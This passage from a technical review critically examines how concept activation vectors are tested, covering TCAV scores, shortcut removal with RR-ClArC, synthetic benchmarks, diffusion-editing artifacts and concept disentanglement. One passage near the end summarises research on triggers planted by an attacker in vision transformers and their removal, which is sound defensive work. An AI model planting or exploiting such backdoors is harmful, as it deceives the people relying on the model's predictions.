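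An error of this kind lowers the TCAV score's distance from 0.5 only if it affects some but not all of the images. If the noise made the sensitivity negative in every image of a class, the TCAV score would be 0 and its distance from 0.5 would be 0.5, the best possible value. The defining part should raise the score of its own class, so comparing the TCAV score with 1 would have been a stricter test.

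Pahde and colleagues also applied Kim and colleagues' significance test, computing 500 versions of each CAV from random subsets of the images. They used a two-sided t-test at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to account for the number of tests. The differences from 0.5 were significant for all types of CAV and all ten parts, apart from a few exceptions mentioned only in the appendix.

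With 500 repetitions, even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1 / √500 = 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. When the subsets come from the same pool of images, they overlap, so the 500 scores aren't fully independent. The test can show that a filter-CAV's score isn't neutral, but the score should be far from neutral in a network that must use the part.

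### Why every method succeeds on ResNet18

Pahde and colleagues attribute the perfect scores on ResNet18 to poor localization. In ResNet18's last convolutional layer, the sensitivity spread over the whole 7 by 7 grid instead of concentrating on the part, so noise in irrelevant regions mattered less. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly.

The architecture of ResNet18 suggests a simpler reason. After its last block of layers, the network averages each filter's output over the grid and passes the averages to a single linear layer. If the researchers took the activations right after the last block, as they did when they compared alignment across the blocks of ResNet18, the head is linear as long as $f$ is the raw class score, not a probability. The TCAV score of any single CAV must then be 0 or 1, and both are 0.5 away from the midpoint, so even a random vector would get a perfect result.

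This would also explain the maps. Averaging over the grid gives every position the same gradient, so a CAV with one entry per filter has the same sensitivity everywhere, whatever the image shows. VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its convolutional layers, with nonlinearities between them, so its sensitivities can differ from image to image. The perfect scores on ResNet18 are therefore probably not evidence that filter-CAVs work well there.

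### Training a shortcut out of a network

An engineer who finds that a network depends on timestamps will want to remove that dependence. Dreyer and colleagues developed a method for this called RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. The engineer continues training the network with an extra penalty, the squared sensitivity to the timestamp CAV:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \left(\nabla f(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2$$

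Squaring penalizes positive and negative sensitivities equally. Training minimizes the usual classification error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, where the engineer chooses $\lambda$. When the gradient is perpendicular to the CAV, the penalty is zero and a small step along the CAV no longer changes the output.

The correction only works as intended if the CAV points in the right direction. Suppose a stamp adds (1, 0) to the activations and a linear head has weights (2, 1), so the stamp raises the class score by 2. If the engineer uses the tilted filter (1, −0.83) as the CAV, the smallest change that brings the penalty to zero gives the head weights of (1.31, 1.57). The dot product of these weights with the filter is zero, but a stamp still raises the class score by 1.31, so about two thirds of the shortcut remains.

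Sample-wise directions can reveal whether a corrected network still relies on the artifact, because they show how the activations respond to an actual stamp. After correction, Pahde and colleagues computed the TCAV score using each image's own $h_i$ in place of the CAV. A score near 0.5 is supposed to mean that the network no longer relies on the artifact. If the extra training changes the feature extractor as well as the head, the sample-wise directions must be computed from the corrected network.

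They corrected four networks for brightness in the X-rays, planted timestamps in the skin photographs and real band-aids. The last network, ViT, is a vision transformer. These are the distances that remained, where lower is better:

| Network | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Lasso | Logistic | Ridge | SVM | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
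| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| ResNet50 | Band-aid | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
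| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| ViT | Brightness | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| ViT | Timestamp | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ViT | Band-aid | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

They also measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact, where higher is better:

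| Network | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Lasso | Logistic | Ridge | SVM | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
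| ResNet50 | Band-aid | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ViT | Brightness | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ViT | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
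| ViT | Band-aid | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The pattern-CAV did best on both measures for VGG16 and the X-rays. The distance fell from 0.29 to 0.14 with the pattern-CAV and to 0.24 with the SVM. Accuracy on brightened X-rays rose from 50% to 75% with the pattern-CAV and to 70% with the SVM. Accuracy on ordinary X-rays stayed at 78% with the pattern-CAV but dropped to 69% with the SVM, because the direction removed also affects other features.

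The pattern-CAV had the highest accuracy or tied for it in 11 of the 12 cases, and was one percentage point behind logistic regression in the other. It did much worse on the remaining distance, winning five cases outright, tying two and losing five. It never won outright for timestamps. On VGG16, logistic regression left a distance of 0.07 and the pattern-CAV left 0.10, a statistically significant difference.

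The vision transformer shows no consistent gain. For brightness, the pattern-CAV reduced the distance from 0.47 to 0.06, but logistic regression reduced it to 0.02. For timestamps, every method left the distance at 0.25 except the SVM, which raised it to 0.50. For band-aids, the pattern-CAV raised the distance from 0.05 to 0.11, the worst result of the five.

### Counting signs after a correction

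For timestamps in VGG16, the two corrections rank differently in the two tables. Logistic regression left the smaller distance, but the corrected network classified only 37% of stamped photographs correctly, compared with 69% after correction with the pattern-CAV. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation are consistent with the accuracy results. The timestamp received 62% of the total relevance before correction, 54% after correction with logistic regression and 26% after correction with the pattern-CAV.

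The contrast is starker in ResNet50 before any correction. Adding timestamps reduced its accuracy from 85% to 51%, and adding band-aids reduced it from 87% to 82%, so it depended far more on timestamps. But the distance was larger for band-aids (0.27) than for timestamps (0.04).

The distance depends only on how many sensitivities are positive, so the sample-wise directions aren't necessarily at fault. If a stamp raises the class score by 10 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5 and the distance is zero, even though the stamp has a large effect. Shrinking every sensitivity also leaves the distance unchanged. A correction that reduced the changes in the three-photograph example from 3, −1 and 7 to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7 would remove 90% of the stamp's effect but leave the TCAV score at 0.67.

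Accuracy on images with the artifact is therefore better evidence that a correction worked, although it misses changes too small to alter the predicted class. The average absolute change in class score between the two versions of each image would also capture these small changes, and it can be computed from the existing image pairs.

### Two sets of results for EfficientNet-B0

In an earlier version of the paper, correcting EfficientNet-B0 with the SVM's CAV hardly reduced the network's dependence on brightness. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and accuracy on brightened X-rays was 50% after correction. In the published version, Pahde and colleagues report a distance of 0.00 and an accuracy of 75%. The results for the uncorrected network are the same in both versions, so the researchers probably corrected the same network in a different way.

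The other methods improved too. The distance fell from 0.37 to 0.00 for the pattern-CAV and from 0.44 to 0.00 for logistic regression, so the cause can't be specific to the SVM. One likely cause is the choice of layer, since the researchers first corrected EfficientNet-B0 only at its last convolutional layer but used one of the last three for the published results.

The strength of the penalty may also have mattered. The earlier experiments covered values of $\lambda$ up to $5 \times 10^9$, with the best one chosen on validation images. For the SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression, the best value was the largest tried, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. In this case, the pattern-CAV no longer outperformed the SVM once the correction worked properly.

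## Other kinds of known answer for testing explanations

A sample-wise direction comes from a network that nobody fully understands, so a researcher can compute the direction exactly and still be unsure that it represents the concept. Other tests avoid this problem by using a different kind of known answer, which the researcher gets by planting the directions, building a rule into the training data, or measuring how the network's output changes.

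### Planted directions

A researcher who builds artificial activations from chosen vectors knows the concept directions for certain. Pahde and colleagues did this with two neurons in their rotated-noise example. Doumanoglou and colleagues used eight dimensions to test their method for learning encoding and decoding directions without labels. They drew five random vectors of length 1, three for concepts and two for distractors. They then built each activation vector as a weighted sum of the five, with varying weights, and added 10 to every entry to keep the values positive.

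Each activation vector represents one patch of an imaginary image, and each patch contains exactly one of three concepts. The concept that is present has a strength between 2.75 and 5, while the two absent concepts have strengths between 0 and 2.25. The distractors vary between 0 and 5 regardless of which concept is present. Each image has two patches, and their concepts determine its class.

The researchers first gave the covariance formula the true strengths. Over all patches, the strength of concept 1 has a variance of 2.10 and a covariance of −0.84 with the strength of each other concept, because a patch with concept 1 never contains another. If the planted directions are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the formula therefore gives

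$$s_1 - 0.40\,s_2 - 0.40\,s_3$$

If the planted directions were perpendicular, this estimate would have a cosine of 0.87 with $s_1$. To fix this, the researchers used only the patches that contain the concept. This removes the two unwanted terms, and the resulting estimates aligned perfectly with the planted directions.

A pattern-CAV would do worse than either. The difference of means is proportional to $s_1 - 0.5\,s_2 - 0.5\,s_3$, which would have a cosine of 0.82 with $s_1$ under the same assumption. As in the example of cars and trees, it describes replacing another concept with concept 1, whereas the planted answer is the effect of adding concept 1 without removing anything. A method can therefore score worse even when the planted answer is certain, because the method measures something slightly different.

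The full method had neither the labels nor the strengths. Each of its three detectors still identified one concept perfectly, and the learned encoding directions again matched the planted ones. The typical error in the estimated strengths was 0.06. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps each detector perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, the error rose to 0.31 and the alignment got worse.

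The data follow the equation the method assumes, so this success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Doumanoglou and colleagues also argue, without running the comparison, that two competing methods must fail on these data: principal component analysis because it only finds perpendicular directions, and non-negative matrix factorization because the planted directions have negative entries.

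The experiment includes a small trained network that predicts the image's class with 96% accuracy. But this classifier takes the artificial activations as its input, so training it doesn't affect the planted directions. The test can't show whether a network that learns from photographs would arrange its activations this way.

For real image networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues needed a substitute for the planted answer. They took an image with the concept, changed its pixels step by step to increase the detector's output, and fitted a line through the resulting activations. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with these lines. Like a sample-wise direction, such a line describes how activations move when an image changes. But the change depends on the detector under test, so a high cosine shows only that the encoding and decoding directions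 are consistent with each other, which they could be even if the detector responded to the wrong concept.

### Relations built into the dataset

A researcher can instead decide which concepts determine the class, generate images that follow this rule, and train a network on them. Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds in this way to check TCAV scores. *Explaining Explainability* introduces Elements, a program that draws several simple objects in each image and lets the researcher control properties such as colour, shape, texture and position.

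One of its classes requires a striped triangle. An image with a striped square and a plain triangle doesn't count, so an accurate network has to combine texture and shape for the same object. TCAV scores for this class should therefore be high for stripes and triangles, and low or not significant for other concepts.

This was the result when every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In a second version of the dataset, only triangles were red, and red also got a high TCAV score. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. The researchers concluded that the network probably didn't use red, and that the high score came from entanglement, an overlap between the CAVs for red and triangle.

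That explanation is plausible, but the perfect result on those images doesn't prove it. A network that required red would have missed striped triangles in other colours, but one that used red only as additional evidence for a triangle would have missed none. That would be a sensible strategy when every red shape is a triangle. One could test for it by drawing a red striped square and checking whether the network classifies it as a striped triangle.

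We can be certain that a rule of this kind holds for the data, but we have to infer from the network's accuracy that the network learned it, and several strategies can be equally accurate on the available images. The rule also doesn't specify a direction in any layer, so we can use it to identify a misleading TCAV score but not to find the correct CAV. For example, the CAVs for crosses had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at another, although shape CAVs were over 93% accurate at every layer. A cross is not evidence for a red square, so the positive score is misleading if the network learned the rule.

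Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use built-in rules to test concept bottleneck models. The models they test learn to predict the named concepts from labelled examples, while post-hoc concept bottleneck models take them from CAVs. In one benchmark, the model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using a rule about their body parts. An ordinary network without named concepts was 88% accurate.

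The researchers trained the standard bottleneck model with two sets of concepts. The first contained the seven concepts in the rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The second replaced that foot concept with the six specific foot shapes that appeared in training, although ten appeared among the test robots.

| Concepts available to the model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
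|---|---|---|
| Those in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those seen in training | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the second set, the model remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after someone had corrected every concept. About 40% of the test robots had an unfamiliar foot shape, and the corrected model classified 77% of these correctly, compared with 92% of the other robots. Because Skirzyński and colleagues knew the rule, they could trace the lower accuracy to the missing concept.

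They also found that a model's output for a concept can contain information about more than that concept. When another AI model had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting every concept reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy from 72% to 54%. Rounding the model's own concept probabilities to yes or no caused a similar drop, although this didn't change which concepts it predicted. The model had apparently used the exact probabilities to pass on other information about the image, a problem known as leakage.

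These benchmarks can score concept predictions, class predictions and the benefit of human corrections, but not CAVs, which analysts use to look for concepts in networks that weren't trained to predict them.

### Measured effects on the output

A third kind of test changes a concept in the input and measures the effect on the explained model's output. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for text. Its three datasets contain artificial medical forum posts, personal statements by job applicants, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

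Each dataset starts with a causal model, a set of equations for how some concepts affect others. In the job applications, for instance, gender affects education and work experience. The researchers draw a value for every concept and give GPT-4o these values, a description of the writer, and a template for the structure of the text. GPT-4o then writes the text.

To change a concept, they keep the random influences in the equations fixed, assign the new value and recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes a second text with the same writer and template. It always chooses its most likely next word, so randomness can't cause a difference between the texts. The result is a structural counterfactual, the text that the same process would have produced if the concept had been different.

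If $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ the counterfactual and $f$ the explained model, the reference effect is

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

For example, if the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being "qualified" in the first text and 50% in the second, the effect on that class is −0.1. Changing the applicant's gender can also change their education, and the effect then includes both changes. In a sample-wise direction, by contrast, the edit is supposed to change only the concept.

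Toker and colleagues compared several explanation methods on five language models. They measured the error in the estimated effects (0 is perfect) and how often a method ranked two effects in the right order (1 is perfect, and random ordering would give about 0.5). The best method looks for a similar text that already has the new concept value, then compares the model's outputs for the two texts. It averaged 0.34 for error and 0.74 for order. Asking a language model to rewrite the original text gave 0.55 and 0.49.

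Rewriting had outperformed matching on CEBaB, an older benchmark of short restaurant reviews with counterfactuals written by people. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on it because they edit short texts much as people do. If so, the earlier ranking partly measured how closely a method imitated human editors.

They also tested a method that combines TCAV with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among concepts, to rank concepts by their overall importance to a model. In the two examples they list for it, only one of the method's top three concepts was among the three with the largest measured effects.

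The effect measured in a model can differ from the relation built into the data. In the job-application equations, age has an effect of 0.91 on the outcome, counted as the total change across the classes. The effect was between 0.50 and 0.61 in three models the researchers trained on those data, and 0.36 in GPT-4o, which they didn't train on them. An explanation of GPT-4o that gave 0.91 would describe the data correctly but not the model.

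None of this shows how a model represents age. Matching needs only GPT-4o's outputs, because it measures the similarity of texts with a separate language model. Toker and colleagues say they don't claim to reveal how language models internally represent real-world phenomena.

### Detection and steering in language models

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests vectors inside trained networks, but without a true vector to compare them with. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma language models. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses serve as examples without it.

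The first test measures how well each vector detects the concept in new text. The difference of means (the pattern-CAV) had an AUC of 0.942 and a linear classifier's weights (a filter-CAV) had 0.940, which isn't a statistically significant difference. A classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, reached 0.914, so we can learn little about the network from a high detection score.

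The second test adds each vector to the model's activations while it writes an answer, a technique called steering. A language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Wu and colleagues combine the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0.

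| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two CAVs detected the concept equally well, but the pattern-CAV steered the model better. This supports Pahde and colleagues' view that patterns are the better vectors to add to activations. The test also avoids the circularity of their alignment score, because the rating depends on the text the model writes. The advantage is modest, since asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than adding either vector.

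A steering score also can't measure how far a vector is from the concept direction, because a vector that produces a concept in the output doesn't have to match the change in activations that the concept causes when it appears in the input. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduce, trains its vector partly to make text with the concept more likely, and it steered more than twice as well as the difference of means.

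### Comparing the four references

Of the four references, only the sample-wise direction gives a target vector inside a network trained on images or text. The measured output effect also comes from the network being explained, but it is the very quantity the explanation should predict. Using a sample-wise direction requires a further inference that the measured difference in activations represents the concept.

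| Known answer | Who or what fixes it | Target vector in a trained network? | What it can score | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted direction | The researcher chooses the vectors | No | Estimated directions | Whether real networks arrange activations this way |
| Relation between concepts and classes | The researcher designs the dataset | No | TCAV scores, concept and class predictions | Whether the network learned the same relation |
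| Measured effect on the output | The explained model's response to a changed input | No | The size and order of estimated effects | How the model represents the concept |
| Sample-wise direction | The explained network's activations for two versions of an image | Yes | CAVs at the chosen layer | Whether the edit isolates the concept, and whether the output depends on it |

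## Does an edited pair isolate one concept?

A sample-wise direction represents a concept only if the two images differ in that concept and nothing else. The green box that Bareeva and colleagues added to their bird scenes breaks this condition whenever it hides the beak. The researchers reply that they compute each CAV from many pairs, which helps reduce the error.

### Accidental and systematic side effects

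This reply works for side effects that are equally likely to raise or lower an activation. Suppose the box raises the first neuron's activation by 3, and the edit also raises or lowers the second neuron's activation by 2, with equal probability. Over $n$ pairs, the second entry of the average difference is then typically $2/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero, which is 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.06 for 1,000.

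A box can hide a beak but never reveal one, so this side effect always has the same sign. Suppose hiding the beak lowers the second neuron's activation by 2. If the box hides the beak in 10% of the images, the average difference is (3, −0.2), which is 4 degrees from the box's direction, (3, 0). If it hides the beak in 90%, the average is (3, −1.8), which is 31 degrees away. Using more pairs brings the average closer to these values, not to (3, 0).

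The reply is therefore sound if the box rarely hides the beak. How often this happens depends mainly on the camera angle, because the box's position relative to the bird is fixed.

The alignment score can't reveal the problem, because the sample-wise directions contain the same side effect. In the 90% case, the contaminated average scores 0.98 while the exact box direction scores only 0.85, so the benchmark would rank the wrong vector first.

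With rendered scenes, a researcher can avoid this by discarding every pair in which the box overlaps the beak, or by putting a different object of the same size in the "without" image so that the beak is hidden in both. With the second option, the difference would describe replacing that object with a green box, as in the FunnyBirds pairs that swap one beak for another.

### Traces of the editing

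When a researcher pastes a band-aid onto a clean photograph, the result may have a hard border or a rim of skin from the photograph the band-aid was cut from. The training data may not have included such borders, and the network's response to them becomes part of the difference. Most pairs will have similar borders, so averaging doesn't remove this response either.

A program that prints a timestamp on an image leaves every other pixel unchanged, but no simple program can add a smile or a moustache. For such concepts, a researcher might use a diffusion model, an AI system that creates or edits images by removing noise step by step. The usual kind compresses the image with an autoencoder, fills in the chosen region of the compressed version, and then decompresses the result. Decompression redraws the whole image, including the parts outside the chosen region.

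Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured the trace that editing leaves in the unedited background, using 30,000 photographs and their edited versions. A linear classifier given only the frequency spectrum of the background distinguished real photographs from edited ones with an AUC of 0.941. Compression and decompression by the autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the change in the background. One detector of AI-generated images labelled 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs passed through the autoencoder without any edit.

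Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region makes the background identical in both images, and the classifier's AUC then falls to 0.500, no better than guessing. The edited region still carries traces of both the autoencoder and the diffusion process, according to *DinoLizer* (2025). *Order within Chaos* (2026) attributes these traces to three causes: the autoencoder smooths away camera noise, the generated content has even less fine-scale variation, and joining it to the rest of the image leaves a seam.

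A trace affects a concept direction only if the network under test responds to it, and some networks may not. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested classifiers built on large general-purpose vision models and found that they recognised fully generated images well but almost never detected when a real photograph had gone through an autoencoder. This result is encouraging, though the models' activations could still change in ways the classifiers didn't use.

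A researcher can check this by putting the "without" image through the same editing process. For a moustache, the diffusion model would redraw the upper lip twice, once with a moustache and once without. Both images would then have similar editing traces, and most of the traces' effect would cancel in the subtraction.

### Edits that change other attributes

Diffusion models can also change attributes that the researcher wanted to keep. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces this to guidance, a technique for making an edit more visible. The model receives a list of attributes, such as "smiling, male, young", and guidance strengthens the influence of every attribute on it, including those that should stay the same.

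In their examples, adding a smile to a face also made the person look older and added glasses. Changing the breast tissue density in a mammogram also added circular skin markers. On chest X-rays, changing the patient's sex raised a classifier's AUC by 10.7 points for attributes that should have stayed the same.

A higher AUC means the edited images show these attributes more clearly, whichever form each image already had, so smiling faces smile more and serious faces look more serious. These two changes would partly cancel in an average over equal numbers of smiling and serious faces, but not if most faces were smiling. In either case, they would distort the individual sample-wise directions.

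Xia and colleagues reduced the unwanted change on the X-rays from 10.7 points to 0.6 by giving the edited attributes and the others separate guidance weights. Their method requires a model trained with labels for those attributes, and someone must decide which ones should stay fixed.

Some methods use a classifier to steer the edit. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, note that searching for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output can produce an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person. If the classifier were the network under test, its activations could change a lot without a moustache appearing in the image. The edit should therefore not depend on that network. Band-aid pairs come close to breaking this rule when the heatmaps used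 to cut out the band-aids come from a CAV in the same network.

### What the network infers from the concept

Even a perfect edit can produce a difference in activations that reflects more than the concept. By the last layers, a network has combined the features it detected earlier into evidence for particular classes. If it has learned that a green box indicates class 1, adding one changes both the activations that represent the box and those that represent class 1.

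Bareeva and colleagues found such an overlap in a network they had trained to make this mistake. They computed the box's pattern-CAV from paired images and projected 500 random clean images onto it. In ResNet18, clean bird images from class 1 scored high on the box direction even though they contained no box.

They then removed the direction from the activations after the last convolutional layer. For an activation vector $a$ and a CAV $v$ of length 1, the correction is

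$$a - v\,\bigl(v \cdot (a - z)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the average activation vector of images without the box. Every image then has the same score along $v$. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Images with the box, before | Images with the box, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
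| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

ResNet18's perfect result on images with the box is not a success, because the correction apparently left both networks giving one answer for every bird. Bareeva and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine, for each class, the share of the network's predictions of that class that are right and the share of the class's images that it finds. If 40.1% of the clean images belong to class 0, a network that always answers "class 0" has an F1 score of 2 × 0.401 / 1.401 = 0.572 for class 0 and zero for class 1, which averages 0.286. ResNet18's reported score is 28.6%. By the same arithmetic, VGG16's score of 37.5% matches a network that always answers "class 1".

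The overlap with class 1 can explain why ResNet18 stopped predicting class 1. It can't explain VGG16, where the correction had the opposite effect.

### Contamination or part of the representation

The head receives only the activations, so if the box changes the prediction, the difference in activations must include something that the head treats as evidence for class 1. One could call this component contamination, because it makes the direction respond to birds without a box, but leaving it out would misdescribe what the box does in this network.

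This argument doesn't require clean class 1 birds to share the direction. The head could respond to two perpendicular signals, one from the box and one from the bird. ResNet18 seems to have used partly the same signal for both, and this overlap is a property of the network rather than an error in the pairs.

A two-neuron example shows why this is awkward for an engineer. Suppose the first neuron responds to the box and the second to evidence for class 1, and the network predicts class 1 when the second neuron's activation is above 2. Clean birds have activations (0, 0) in class 0 and (0, 4) in class 1. Adding a box to a class 0 bird changes its activations to (3, 4), so the sample-wise direction is (3, 4).

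Removing this direction correctly returns the boxed bird to (0, 0). But it also moves the clean class 1 bird from (0, 4) to (−1.92, 1.44), and the network now assigns that bird to class 0. Removing the "pure" box direction, (3, 0), does not move clean birds. But it moves the boxed bird to (0, 4), where the network still predicts class 1, so the fault remains.

Bareeva and colleagues avoid this choice by applying the correction only when a separate classifier detects the box. ResNet18's accuracy was then 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. The other two networks kept most of their accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on images with the box was only 3.0%.

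An earlier layer may offer a cleaner direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, 2026) studied networks in which an attacker had planted a trigger, a pattern that makes the network predict a target class. They averaged the paired differences, as for a pattern-CAV, and used the direction from the layer where the effect of adding or subtracting it rose sharply. They then changed the weights so that the network could no longer write along that direction. Across 33 networks, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

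Overall accuracy is a weak test when there are many classes, because a network with 100 classes could stop predicting the target class and lose less than one point. The CIFAR10 networks are more informative because they have only ten classes. Losing the target class would have lowered their clean accuracy by about 9.5 points, but it fell by only 1.5. In these networks, the trigger's direction was mostly separate from the features of the target class.

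Karayalçin and colleagues also suggest that subtracting the direction in later layers might stop the network from ever predicting the target class, which would be the same problem as in ResNet18. A researcher who wants the direction of the box itself should therefore compare several layers and distrust a late layer where clean images of the associated class score high.

Inference doesn't explain every overlap. In the harder FunnyBirds set, ten background objects appeared only with class 0. But in EfficientNet-B0, the directions of five of these objects pointed away from the average direction of class 0, and the direction of another had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with class 2, which never contained that object. Such high similarities between unrelated things would be expected if the layer's activations vary mostly along a few directions.

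### Concepts that occur together

CAVs for different concepts also overlap when the concepts often occur in the same images. In CelebA, many men with a moustache also wear a necktie, so the difference of means for "necktie" includes part of the direction for "moustache". Paired images avoid this source of overlap, because the editor can add a necktie without adding a moustache. But a network trained on photographs where the two often occur together may use overlapping directions for them, and then the directions computed from even perfect pairs will overlap.

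Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, treat overlap as a fault to be corrected. They fit the CAVs for all concepts together and add a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert C C^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

$L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual error for pattern-CAVs, $C$ has one CAV per row, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the CAVs have length 1, $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.6 therefore add 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, and perpendicular ones add nothing. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs.

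The experiments used VGG16 and ResNet18 on the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA and on FunnyBirds with 50 classes. The FunnyBirds images were made so that each type of beak appeared with one particular tail in 70% of cases and with each of two other tails in 15%. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were almost perfectly perpendicular in every experiment.

The paper uses AUC as a proxy for whether the CAVs still point in the right direction. Average AUC hardly fell, although it rose for some attributes, such as "pale skin", and fell for others, such as "young". AUC dropped sharply when $\alpha$ was very large, because the penalty then outweighs the data and any set of perpendicular vectors satisfies it.

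AUC is a poor proxy for this purpose. In the rotated-noise example, the filter had the higher AUC even though it was 40 degrees from the concept direction. The penalty may turn pattern-CAVs into something like filters, since a vector perpendicular to the necktie direction doesn't respond to neckties. This could explain why AUC rises slightly at the start of most of the experiments, though Erogullari and colleagues attribute the rise to fitting the CAVs jointly.

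### Does a right angle bring a CAV closer to the network's own direction?

The answer depends on where the overlap comes from. Suppose that in some layer beak 1 adds (1, 0) and tail 1 adds (0, 1), ignoring the other parts. Tail 1 appears on 70% of the birds with beak 1 and on 15% of the rest, so the pattern-CAV for the beak is (1, 0.55). If the four beaks are equally common, the pattern-CAV for the tail is (0.50, 1). Suppose the penalty then turns both pattern-CAVs outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular. For comparison, consider a network in which tail 1 adds (0.6, 0.8) instead.

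| Network's own directions | CAV | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Beak | 29° | 1° |
| Perpendicular: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Tail | 27° | 1° |
| Overlapping: (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | Beak | 18° | 18° |
| Overlapping: (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | Tail | 17° | 19° |

In the first network, all of the overlap came from the example images, and the penalty removes almost all of the error. In the second, the penalty moves the CAVs past the correct directions, leaving them about as far off on the other side. With paired images, both CAVs in the second network would have been exactly right before the penalty, which would then have turned each of them 18 degrees away from the correct direction.

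Erogullari and colleagues point out that a layer has many more neurons than there are labelled concepts, so there is room for all 40 CAVs to be perpendicular. That doesn't mean the network uses perpendicular vectors for these concepts, because it also has to represent everything that nobody labelled. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that once a layer has more concept directions than neurons, at least two of them can't be perpendicular.

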